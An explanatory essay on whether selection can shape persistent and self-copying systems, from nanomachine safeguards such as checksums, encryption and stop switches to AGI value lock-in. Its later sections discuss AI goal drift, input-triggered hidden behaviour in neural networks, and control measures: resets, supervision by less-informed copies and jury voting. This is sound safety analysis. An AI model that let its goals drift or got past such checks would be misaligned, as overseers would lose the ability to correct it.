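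The result changes when this founder can also pass on the ability to have offspring, even if at most one in five of its young inherit it. The population shrinks at first, recovers to its original size by about the hundredth round and stays there. But individuals with a 99% chance of survival never make up more than about 5% of the population, because each newborn's chance is drawn afresh, regardless of its parent's. When offspring inherit their parent's chance of survival exactly, those with a 99% chance rapidly take over.

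In the last two simulations, heredity evolves. In the first, small random changes can make parents better or worse at passing on the ability to reproduce. After about 104,000 rounds, more than 99.5% of the population can reproduce, up from about a tenth. In the second, Bourrat starts with a population of reproducers and lets the inheritance of survival rates vary in the same way. It becomes as faithful as possible in the model after about 133,000 rounds. Selection can thus produce faithful copying, which need not be there at the start.

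The simulations are weaker evidence that lasting alone gives selection much power. Bourrat adds the first parent to the population manually, and the survivors never produce one. Each later gain in what selection can do comes from better copying. A store of durable machines that can't build other machines would presumably keep behaving like the first simulation, with the more fragile machines disappearing first. One machine able to make copies that could make further copies would be enough to change that.

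### What repair adds

A cathedral or a power grid, unlike a grain of quartz, changes while it lasts. People replace its parts, sometimes with different ones, and later repairs start from the result. Arthur argues that a single object of this kind can undergo cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and variation isn't so fast that it destroys earlier gains. The combination lock meets all three conditions and accumulates 108 bits, even though there is only one lock.

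Carpenters who mend a wooden bridge with whatever timber is at hand might use oak half the time and pine the other half. If an oak plank lasts 40 years and a pine plank 10, the bridge will end up about four-fifths oak, although nobody prefers oak. The share of oak stops rising there because the carpenters keep bringing pine. If they notice which planks last and order more oak, the share can rise further, since the success of old planks now affects the choice of new ones. Arthur calls this kind of continuity memory, and it takes the place of heredity.

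How people repair the bridge therefore matters more than whether it survives. If they restore every plank to the original drawings, they are copying it exactly, and the bridge never changes. But if they allow substitutions, it can go through any number of rounds of change. The limit that applied to a million unchanging objects then no longer holds, because each repair can introduce something new.

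Too much disturbance undoes the gains. Suppose each wheel showing a right letter has some chance per second of slipping and landing at random, while the wrong wheels keep spinning. Arthur's model implies that the lock will hover around 18 right letters out of 23 if that chance is 1%, and between six and seven if it is 10%. At a high enough rate of slipping, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search is effectively random.

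The lock example makes improvements easy to keep, because it assumes that correct wheels stay in place. In a real object, something has to preserve an improvement. Durable parts can do this by themselves, as oak does in the bridge, and so can maintenance crews. But a change that benefits only the whole object may have nothing to preserve it. A bad enough change also destroys the object and everything it has accumulated, and if there was only one object, no other remains to continue the process.

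Hermida and Okasha (2025) raise a related objection to the Darwinian version of Gaia. A feature that helps a system last is a by-product, not an adaptation, unless it is there *because* it helps the system last. They also distinguish explanations based on sorting among members of a population from explanations based on change in one thing over time. Natural selection is ordinarily the first kind of explanation. They conclude that selection for persistence does not answer the main evolutionary criticisms of Gaia.

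Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who defend Gaia, concede in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that selection by survival is almost a tautology when the survivors stay the same, because it amounts to saying only that things that survive have what it takes to survive. They think it begins to explain something once the survivors also change, and that whether the result should be called "Darwinian" is irrelevant. Researchers have begun to simulate this kind of selection, for example among different versions of the cycles that move chemicals through the Earth and its living things (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025, *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*).

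Living things that seem merely to last also benefit from copying inside them. Godfrey-Smith points out that each branch of an old oak is a separate line of dividing cells. A mutation at the growing tip passes to the new wood and eventually to the pollen and seeds of that branch, so two branches may carry cells whose last common ancestor lived hundreds of years ago. For cells in distant parts of an aspen grove, that ancestor can have lived many thousands of years ago. The tree or grove persists as one individual while its cells multiply and diverge. A bridge has no population of dividing cells, and its planks are reproduced only if the carpenters copy the ones that served well.

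## Can a self-copying machine be made unable to evolve?

The cells in different branches of an old oak diverge because each branch copies its own mutations. Engineers who wanted machines to multiply without diverging would have to make the copying exact and keep it exact. Many of the ideas for doing this come from molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical kind of manufacturing in which machines smaller than a cell would build things atom by atom. Some proposals include machines that copy themselves, and their designers wanted to ensure that these machines would never turn into anything else.

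Exact copying is the only form of preservation here, so if the makers release two designs, one can still displace the other. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the nanotechnologists Freitas and Merkle (2004) borrow a distinction from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Things that multiply and pass on their characteristics are "units of selection", and they become "units of evolution" only if their copying also produces new variants. The engineers want to prevent copying from producing these variants.

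### Why small changes break designed machines

In 1989 the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems* that a machine could copy itself without being able to evolve. The website Futurismic later printed his summary of the argument. Anything that evolves must be able to absorb small, uncoordinated structural changes and sometimes benefit from them. After each change it must still work well enough to compete. Organisms meet these conditions, which affects how they are organised and how they develop. Designed machines generally don't, and they don't need to, because an engineer can change many parts at once and the intermediate designs only have to be useful as ideas.

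Suppose a machine would work better if its quarter-inch pipes were half an inch wide. The fittings, valves and supports would have to change too. If that takes ten separate errors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given copy, all ten will occur together in one copy out of 10⁶⁰. A copy with only some of the errors will probably leak. Animals tolerate isolated changes better because their tissues grow to fit one another. A mutation that lengthens a leg bone doesn't also have to specify longer skin and blood vessels.

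The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, uses the example of pipes in *Organic vs machine evolution* to raise an objection. Inherited errors occur in a machine's instructions, and if those instructions are highly compressed, a single bit might set the size of every pipe and fitting. Flipping that bit would change all the parts together, and the machine would still work.

Whether Drexler's argument holds therefore depends on how the makers write the instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could reproduce itself, wanted machines that could grow more complex over generations. He preferred a recipe, which describes the steps of construction, to a blueprint, which describes the pieces. An error early in a recipe can have large effects. Freitas and Merkle conclude that makers who want to prevent evolution should use a blueprint instead.

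Experiments with self-copying computer programs give Drexler some support. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, cite work in Avida, a simulated world where such programs mutate and compete. A program there can copy itself but be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops the copying. Showing that every mutation stops the copying would be harder for a large machine. If its instructions were 100 million bits long, a fast simulation might test all 100 million single-bit errors, but there would be about five million billion possible pairs of errors.

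### Stopping altered copies

Designers can add safeguards rather than rely on natural brittleness. The simplest that Freitas and Merkle describe is a checksum, a short number that the machine calculates from its instructions. If the result differs from a stored value, construction halts, or the machine marks itself for disposal.

The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend the further step of encrypting the instructions so that any copying error randomises the whole blueprint. Even a compressed instruction for pipe sizes would then be safe, because flipping one bit of the encrypted text would scramble everything else too, and no small error could turn one working design into another.

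A reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* asked why the machine's instructions should be encrypted when a checksum would take less work. Another reader answered that if the part that verifies the checksum breaks, an altered machine might still work, whereas a machine whose decryption part breaks can't read its instructions and so can't build anything.

A third option is to leave the instructions out of the machine. Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture. A central computer sends each step to many simple builders, which carry it out without storing the plan. They compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. A builder with no stored plan can't pass on an altered one, and it can't work without the signal.

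In 1989, Merkle also advised designers to leave out sex, meaning any exchange of instructions between machines. Organisms, even bacteria, exchange DNA, so useful mutations that arose in different lines can end up together in one descendant. Without exchange, a single line has to acquire them all itself.

### How many errors would get through?

Say the instructions are 100 million bits long, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong in a new copy. Ellery and Eiben, who are planning a self-copying machine for the Moon, write that space systems routinely achieve that rate. They also consider a limit of a million machines. If R is the error rate per bit, L the length in bits, N the number of copies and c the length of the checksum, the expected number of altered copies that pass the check is

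E = N(1 − e^(−RL)) / 2^c

The chance that a copy has no errors is e^(−RL). RL is 0.1, so about 9.5% of copies have at least one error. Dividing by 2^c assumes that an altered copy is no more likely than a random string of bits to match the checksum.

| Length of checksum | Expected undetected altered copies in a million |
|---|---|
| None | 95,000 |
| 16 bits | 1.5 |
| 32 bits | 0.00002 |
| 64 bits | 0.000000000000005 |

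Nanodevices could be far more numerous. A population that starts with one machine and doubles every 1,000 seconds would make enough copies in about 19 hours for one altered copy to pass a 64-bit checksum undetected. But each bit added to the checksum halves the risk. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and a machine that stores 100 million bits needs at least 100 million atoms, so the Earth could supply material for at most about 10⁴² machines. With a 256-bit checksum, the expected number of undetected errors in making all of them is about 10⁻³⁶.

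The checker is a weaker point than the checksum. If one checker in a million fails, a population of a million machines will include about one with a failed checker, and that machine has nearly a one-in-ten chance of making an altered copy. That risk is about four thousand times the risk from the 32-bit checksum. If an altered copy is made, its own checker will end the lineage, unless the error also disabled that checker.

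A checksum also requires fairly accurate copying. At an error rate of one in a million, which Ellery and Eiben describe as typical of spacecraft communications, each copy would contain about 100 errors and the machines would reject virtually every copy. To correct these errors, Ellery and Eiben suggest storing five copies of the instructions, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle, and adding further layers of coding. If the machine uses the majority value of each bit and errors in the five copies are independent, the result is wrong only when at least three copies have the same bit wrong. The error rate then falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁷, and a million machines can be expected to include about 0.001 altered copies even without a checksum.

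Designers can use error correction to make the expected wait for an undetected error in a machine's stored instructions much longer than the life of the Sun. The chance of such an error never reaches zero, so Ellery and Eiben are strictly right to treat some divergence as inevitable and to note that error correction might only slow evolution. Physical faults and learning are harder to deal with than errors in stored instructions.

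### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion to Drexler's in 2007 by asking how much selection pressure there would be, instead of whether there would be any. His list of conditions, which together are enough for selection to build complex adaptations, is roughly:

1. The things replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction also vary substantially.
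4. The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics faithfully over many generations.
6. Births are frequent enough to replace much of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues for many rounds.

Companies don't evolve much by selection, mainly because they pass on too little of their character. Much of that character comes from senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA has about one error per 100 million bases per generation, so its information can last for millions of generations. Companies have also had few generations in which to evolve. Yudkowsky estimates that even if they copied themselves with digital fidelity, they would be at most ten generations into the equivalent of life's earliest stage.

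Some commenters thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong unit of selection. Companies adopt documents, software and business methods from one another, and one reader cited Eric Beinhocker's view, in *The Origin of Wealth*, that selection acts on business plans. Another doubted that people copy business plans accurately, since ideas lose precision as they pass from person to person. Software doesn't have this problem, so Yudkowsky's point about inheritance is stronger for a company's character than for its code.

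Nanodevices could copy themselves faithfully for thousands of generations, but they would hardly vary. This would limit their evolution because Price's equation depends on covariance, which can be tiny even when the correlation is perfect. For example, one quantity might range from 0 to 9 while another, perfectly correlated with it, ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009.

Copying would also soon stop. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 10⁴² machines in 140 doublings, or about 39 hours, and use up the Earth. After that, machines made of diamond would need little rebuilding except after an asteroid strike, and Yudkowsky estimates that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. This doesn't reassure him, because his greatest fear about such machines is that they could consume the Earth and then nothing interesting would ever happen again.

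### Faults that copy themselves

The safeguards above all protect the instructions, but a machine could also inherit a fault from the tools that built it. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagined a robot arm with an error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. Checksums, encryption and broadcasting would not help, because the instructions would contain no errors.

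Building errors could well be common. Freitas and Merkle describe a minimal molecular assembler, designed by Drexler in 1992, that has about 20 million atoms and can tolerate one error per 100 million operations. If placing each atom takes one operation, nearly one machine in five would have a defect at that error rate. More mature systems are expected to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations, which would leave a defect in one machine in 50 million. Few of these defects would be passed on, since a machine with a bent arm, for example, would have to build a working machine whose arm was bent in the same way.

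Yudkowsky replies that even a fault passed on to a machine's copies would rarely speed up copying much. In his example, a normal machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, while one with a helpful fault needs one fewer carbon atom and so takes 999.99999 seconds. The faulty machine's descendants gain about one part in 100 million on the normal ones per generation. In the 39 hours the machines take to fill the Earth, their share would grow by only about a millionth of its starting value. If the machines then kept wearing out and replacing one another at the same pace, the ratio of faulty to normal machines would double about every 3,200 years.

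Most such lines would die out by chance long before that. Under Yudkowsky's rule for genes, a new mutation's chance of spreading through a population is about twice its advantage, so a 3% advantage gives about a 6% chance. The same rule would give a single faulty machine in a full population about one chance in 50 million of spreading.

These results depend heavily on the size of the advantage, which Yudkowsky made up for illustration. A fault that saved 1% of the copying time, perhaps by making a machine skip an inspection, would double the ratio of faulty to normal machines in little more than a day. The reply is more convincing about complex adaptations. A bent arm can carry very little information compared with a string of 100 million bits, so such faults have few ways to build on one another. Designers could also stop the faults from being inherited by inspecting each new arm against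 an outside standard, or by making all the arms in one factory.

### The broken stop switch

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can do great harm without building anything complex. Suppose nanodevices copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If an error in one device's code leaves its descendants without a working circuit, they keep multiplying after all the others have stopped, which takes only one step of selection.

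The objection is correct, and Yudkowsky's conditions don't answer it, because they are conditions for complex adaptations. If flipping one particular bit disables the switch, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the fault can be expected about once in a billion copies. A population that doubles every 1,000 seconds gets there in a little over eight hours. (Biologists who put engineered gene circuits into bacteria have a similar problem, since a mutation that breaks the circuit can help a cell to multiply.)

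Encryption and checksums solve this problem if the error begins in the instructions. A switch that breaks in only one machine is less dangerous, because that machine still builds its copies from correct instructions. Their switches work, so only the original keeps copying. But if the original design contains a mistake, exact copying reproduces it in every machine.

A machine that needs outside supplies to keep copying would be safer than one that needs a signal to stop. The Foresight guidelines suggest making machines dependent on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, and metals such as tungsten and nickel from central depots on the Moon. Cutting off either supply would stop further copying. The machines would also have a limit on the number of generations, modeled on the way chromosome tips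 shorten as cells divide. In the plan, each machine would make two more, producing about two million over 13 generations. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that supplying that many from a few central depots could become a bottleneck.

They reject the most secure option, making every machine in a central factory, because it would give up the exponential growth that makes self-copying attractive. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, thinks manufacturing can do without independent self-copying machines. Specialised tools could work together in a factory, and each on its own would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket".

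All these measures depend on makers being willing to use them. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post predicted that makers wouldn't use them, because a machine that must constantly decrypt its instructions and can't adapt to new threats is at a disadvantage. Freitas and Merkle expect evolvable hardware to develop new capabilities faster than centrally planned machinery, which would tempt makers to build it. This is one reason they want the law to ban unsafe designs.

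### Can error correction cover everything?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the risks of AI, argue that no system of error correction could cover everything that matters. Their theory, set out in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, is that if AI systems were comprehensive enough to form self-sufficient machine ecosystems, evolutionary pressures would gradually push them towards expanding themselves, until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life.

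In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen begins with the fact that hardware wears out, so an AI surviving without people would have to use its existing parts to make new ones. Parts differ in microscopic ways, and some of these differences affect how long a part lasts or what it helps to build. Ellen therefore counts every stable physical feature of the hardware as "code", including features that no program records. Among quadrillions of variants, some must have an advantage. Having a single AI run everything wouldn't prevent selection, because its parts would still be a population.

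Ellen then argues that errors become harder to define as systems become more complicated. A computer can correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. But a list of forbidden words isn't enough to tell whether "kill" is an error in a program's output, since the word might refer to a film or to blocking a bill in parliament. A neural network can contain harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. In a self-maintaining AI, harm might come from interactions among mines, refineries and power stations, with no single faulty part.

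To keep the machine from evolving, a controller would have to detect what is happening, model it, predict the effects, compare them with a standard and correct them. Each step misses something, and the gaps compound. The controller also runs on hardware that wears out, so it would need a controller of its own.

This establishes less than Ellen claims. Some parts will almost certainly last better than others, but the difference may be as small as the one part in 100 million in Yudkowsky's example. For selection to accumulate changes, old parts must also pass on their quirks faithfully, not just influence new parts. A scratch on a machine tool may spoil the chips it makes without causing the next tool to have the same scratch. Without faithful copying, selection mostly removes existing variants.

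The timing is uncertain too. Ellen expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most, and cites a trend in energy use that, if it continued, would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That trend is about economic growth and would be just as alarming without selection. Ellen leaves the calculation of rates to others. One commenter expects the effect to be too weak to measure before the Sun explodes, but doesn't offer a calculation either.

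The argument is more persuasive for systems that learn. Another commenter suggested that an AI could keep its central controller fixed by storing redundant copies, and let only the machines it controls adapt. A stored copy can protect anything meant to stay the same, including a written goal. But when a system learns something new, there is no earlier copy to check the lesson against, and a checksum can't show whether the lesson is good or bad.

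Ellery and Eiben avoid this problem by banning learning. Engineers would train the lunar machines' neural circuits in advance and then fix the connection strengths. But the circuits are analogue, and each one is slightly different when manufactured. Ellery and Eiben admit that this is a quandary, because the machines need some adjustment to work properly and the ban on learning is supposed to prevent it.

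## Can minds and institutions keep their goals unchanged for very long periods?

Ellery and Eiben can consider a ban on learning because their machines only have to build more machines on the Moon. A government or a court that lasts for centuries faces situations its founders never imagined, so whoever runs it has to keep learning. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution could still pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) did its work. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The result would be a lock-in, a state in which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it.

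The plan relies on exact copying to preserve the goals. The institution's survival would be almost guaranteed because spare copies of its records, software and equipment would exist all over the world. The plan also assumes that the institution is so dominant that no rival can challenge it.

### Why past governments changed

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have failed to last, beginning with foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no human outsiders to invade or influence it.

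Rulers also die, and their successors have different ideas. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, since it found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Machines need not age at all, and Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that people who lived as software and never died could soon fill all the available room, leaving no place for a new generation with new values. The shares of the immortal machines described earlier stopped changing for the same reason.

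New technologies have favoured some values over others. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which worked better with hierarchies, and people came to accept hierarchy more readily. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once there was nothing important left to invent. They could stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

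Rebellion is the last of the four. A coup usually needs soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did those jobs, nobody in a key position would defect. This depends on solving the alignment problem of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, ban faster-moving competitors and spend as much as it liked on inspecting its own systems.

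The paper doesn't present its list of four problems as complete. It uses the list to argue that the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about future ones. That is reasonable, but a regime free of all four problems could still fail for another reason.

### Storing a goal for a billion years

The majority vote that Ellery and Eiben suggest for their lunar machines can also protect data in long-term storage, if a computer regularly resets every copy of a bit to the majority value. A reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (8 million billion bits) intact for a billion years. To answer, Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed one reset a day.

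With five copies, a bit is lost only if at least three of them flip on the same day. There are 10 ways to choose three copies out of five, so the daily chance is about

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

A billion years contains 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, which brings the chance of losing a given bit to about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong within a billion years | Expected number of such bits in a petabyte |
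|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly all |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 6.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.000000000000005 |

Accidents can also destroy a whole data centre. Finnveden supposes that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and that staff replace a failed site within a day. With five sites, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is about 0.04% over the billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes for one petabyte of data.

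The reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96% of its storage this way would lose ground to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need so much protection. The reader was also right that any fixed amount of redundancy fails eventually. At the rates in the table, a petabyte with five copies of each bit would have its first error after about ten trillion years on average.

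Repeating every bit is simple but wasteful. Wolfram Science's *Error-correcting codes* describes the usual alternative, which replaces each block of data with a longer codeword and uses only codewords that differ from one another in several places. The computer repairs a damaged codeword by replacing it with the valid one that differs from it least. One well-known code turns 4 bits into 7, whereas correcting one error by repetition would take 12. Any two of the 7-bit codewords differ in at least three places, so a codeword with one wrong bit is still closer to the original than to any other.

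Claude Shannon proved in his 1948 noisy-channel theorem that error-correcting codes can make the chance of error in a long enough message as small as anyone wants, while lengthening the message only by a fixed factor that depends on how noisy the channel is. Plain repetition, by contrast, always needs more copies to become more reliable. If 1% of the bits flip at random, an error-correcting code needs only about 9% extra length in principle.

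All these figures assume that errors happen independently. The paper considers this fair for small hardware faults but not for larger events, because a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once. Spreading the copies around the world helps only if at least one site survives. If something destroyed all five sites together once every ten million years, it would happen about 100 times in a billion years, and adding a sixth site that it would also destroy wouldn't help.

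The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster will permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Machines would probably do much better than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, but machines could run on nuclear or stored energy until the dust settled.

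### Computing with parts that fail

An institution also has to use its goals in calculations, where an early error can spoil everything that follows. The simplest protection is to break a calculation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common answer. If each piece is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, and a majority of fifteen less than once in a trillion. Tripling the hardware therefore allows a calculation more than ten million times as long at the same risk.

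This is an example of a general result that goes back to John von Neumann in 1952. The number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of *w* steps takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Von Neumann's method still works when the parts that count the votes can also fail, as long as they fail rarely enough.

Von Neumann's circuits still need a complicated layout that never breaks, but the mathematician Péter Gács managed without one. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács 1986) considers a row of identical cells. At each tick of a clock, every cell updates its state by the same rule, based on its own state and those of its neighbours, with a small constant chance of error. Gács constructed an infinite row that keeps information about its initial state indefinitely and can carry out arbitrarily large calculations.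 This disproved a conjecture in statistical physics that every such row eventually loses that information if any change of state always has some chance of happening.

In Gács's construction, groups of cells act together as larger cells, groups of those act as still larger ones, and so on. Each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below. The grouping exists only in the states of the cells, so errors damage it too and the cells have to keep repairing it. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, notes that an earlier three-dimensional design needed almost none of this structure because a simple voting rule did all the correcting. No such rule exists for a single row of cells.

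Gács's proof is the best evidence that noise alone does not make forgetting inevitable, but it rests on assumptions that no real machine fully meets. The row of cells must be infinite, because a finite row will eventually suffer enough simultaneous errors to lose its memory, although a longer row should last longer. The error rate must be below a certain threshold, and large clusters of errors must be correspondingly rare. A cell must also work normally again after an error, so nothing ever wears out or loses power. A real machine would need an institution to repair and power it.

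### When the text survives but its meaning changes

A perfectly preserved text can still leave later readers unsure what to do. The Bible has influenced people for many centuries, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that its writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies. The proposed solution is to store minds instead. These might be detailed computer emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed at length with the founders what, say, "preserving democracy" means in many difficult cases.

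But a mind that judges new situations has to learn about them, and error correction does not prevent changes that occur when a machine works as designed. People's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could perhaps leave out the first three influences, but an institution that could never respond to an argument would be of little use.

How serious this is depends on how AI systems store their goals. In humans, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if the same is true of AGI, anything it learns might shift them slightly. If a system instead kept its goal in a separate file, protecting the file would preserve the goal's wording, but its meaning would still depend on concepts the system has learned. A machine ordered to protect all citizens, for example, would have to decide at some point whether a software copy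 of a citizen counts.

Self-improvement makes goals harder to preserve because it can involve so many changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI that rewrites itself a billion times is bound to go wrong unless it can prove each change correct. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of the goal surviving all billion would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. For a 99% chance of success, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 billion. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik quotes this argument but doubts that such proofs are practical. He suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it.

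### Resets, juries and limits on inquiry

The simplest remedy *AGI and Lock-in* offers for goal drift is to restore systems to an earlier state. Suppose AI systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of drifting from their goals. After a thousand years without resets, about 63% would have drifted. With daily resets, no more than about three in a million would have drifted at any given time. Resets also remove heredity, because a system that has drifted passes nothing on, so selection among variants can't accumulate.

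Daily resets suit routine work, but a researcher who has to think about a problem for years can't start afresh every morning. One proposal for such jobs is supervision by copies that have learned less. These copies would have to approve each new idea or design, and could at least block catastrophic actions.

For an important decision, the institution could run many copies of the original mind as a jury. Each copy would receive a different summary of the facts, with the arguments in a different order, and the copies would then compare conclusions. This works well against random drift. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the copies share. If there is a 1% chance that some argument will mislead every copy, that risk stays at 1% however many copies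 vote.

One reader raised this kind of error in a comment on the paper. For example, in a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, an AI system might find a convincing but false argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument seems convincing because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new design produces something else. Finnveden replied that a careful civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different reviewers check it. That should catch many errors, though only if some reviewers don't share the flaw.

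Juries and supervisors also need a way to distinguish drift from learning. One test in the paper is to give a less-informed copy a faithful summary of what a better-informed copy has concluded, and see whether the first copy objects that the second has broken a rule the first never wanted broken. This would catch some corruption, but it is biased towards older views. An honest judge from 1700 would object to many conclusions that later judges reached for good reasons.

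If a subject kept causing disagreements, the institution could forbid its systems from thinking about it. A very cautious institution could stop all philosophy, and an even more cautious one could also stop technological progress so that no new kind of situation arose. The paper is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because that stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But an institution that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

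Stopping philosophy alone may not be possible, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The same reader also objected to treating feasibility as the main issue. If the only reliable way to keep a goal fixed meant losing 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than feasibility. Finnveden suggested that a ban on philosophy could be enforced by giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea.

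The paper treats its arguments about storage and outside threats as solid, and those about alignment and drift as less certain. It concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. It makes an exception for philosophically ambitious institutions, because if careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep a wide variety of goals.

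### Do long-lived things keep their values?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks immortality has little to do with whether goals stay unchanged. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal and still change their values a great deal. Software also changes over time, and it "consistently rots".

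Firms change partly because their people do, which limits the comparison with systems that preserve their parts. Software is a closer comparison. An old program that no longer runs is often identical, bit for bit, to the one that worked when it was released. It fails because the computers and other programs around it have changed. Its owners can update it, or they can keep it the same by running it on a simulation of the old computer, which makes it harder to use with anything new. An institution with fixed goals would have a similar choice between adapting and isolating itself.

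Error correction doesn't address another of Hanson's objections. Tomasik quotes a 2018 post in which Hanson grants that AI systems might keep their values in small, redundantly stored parts, insulated from everything else they learn. Hanson still expects the values of such systems to drift, because some systems will gain influence over others. In Price's equation, insulation would remove the transmission term and leave the selection term unchanged.

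Karnofsky wrote his 2021 post partly in response to Hanson. He accepted that a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and that technology is less likely to remove this source of change than to remove ageing or natural disasters. But he thought this threat might end too, for example if the first power to develop advanced AI gained a lead equal to centuries of progress, or if space settlements turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He also thought continued competition could make the future predictable by filling the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings.

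In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested how values might keep fixed shares of influence even without a dominant power. If machines faithfully adopted their owners' values, and most income came from investments instead of wages, someone who owned 1% of the world's wealth could keep 1% of its influence as the economy grew. Tomasik replies that investors choose different companies, and some do better than others. Wars and redistribution also target particular groups, so the losses they cause aren't random. Christiano agreed that the shares would be constant only on average, so some values could disappear by bad luck.

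Tomasik leans towards thinking that it's hard to preserve goals for very long periods, though he doesn't think goal drift is inevitable. An agent that loves books has reason to resist a change that would make it enjoy burning them, and digital minds could protect themselves in ways humans can't. But AI could also speed up drift. Human brains are similar to one another and change slowly, which may explain why some values appear in every culture, whereas people can rewrite software quickly. If future society consists of many interacting systems with no single goal, it isn't clear what anyone would be preserving.

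### Could stability build up over time?

*AGI and Lock-in* includes a statistical argument for expecting lock-in eventually. If each of many societies had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of settling into a social order that never ends, about 63% would have done so after 10,000 years and more than 99% after 50,000 years. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it falls into a hole. Such orders accumulate because they last, even if nobody prefers them. The conclusion weakens if these orders can collapse. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing per year, about 9% of societies would be outside a lasting order at any time in the long run, and every society would eventually get another chance to change.

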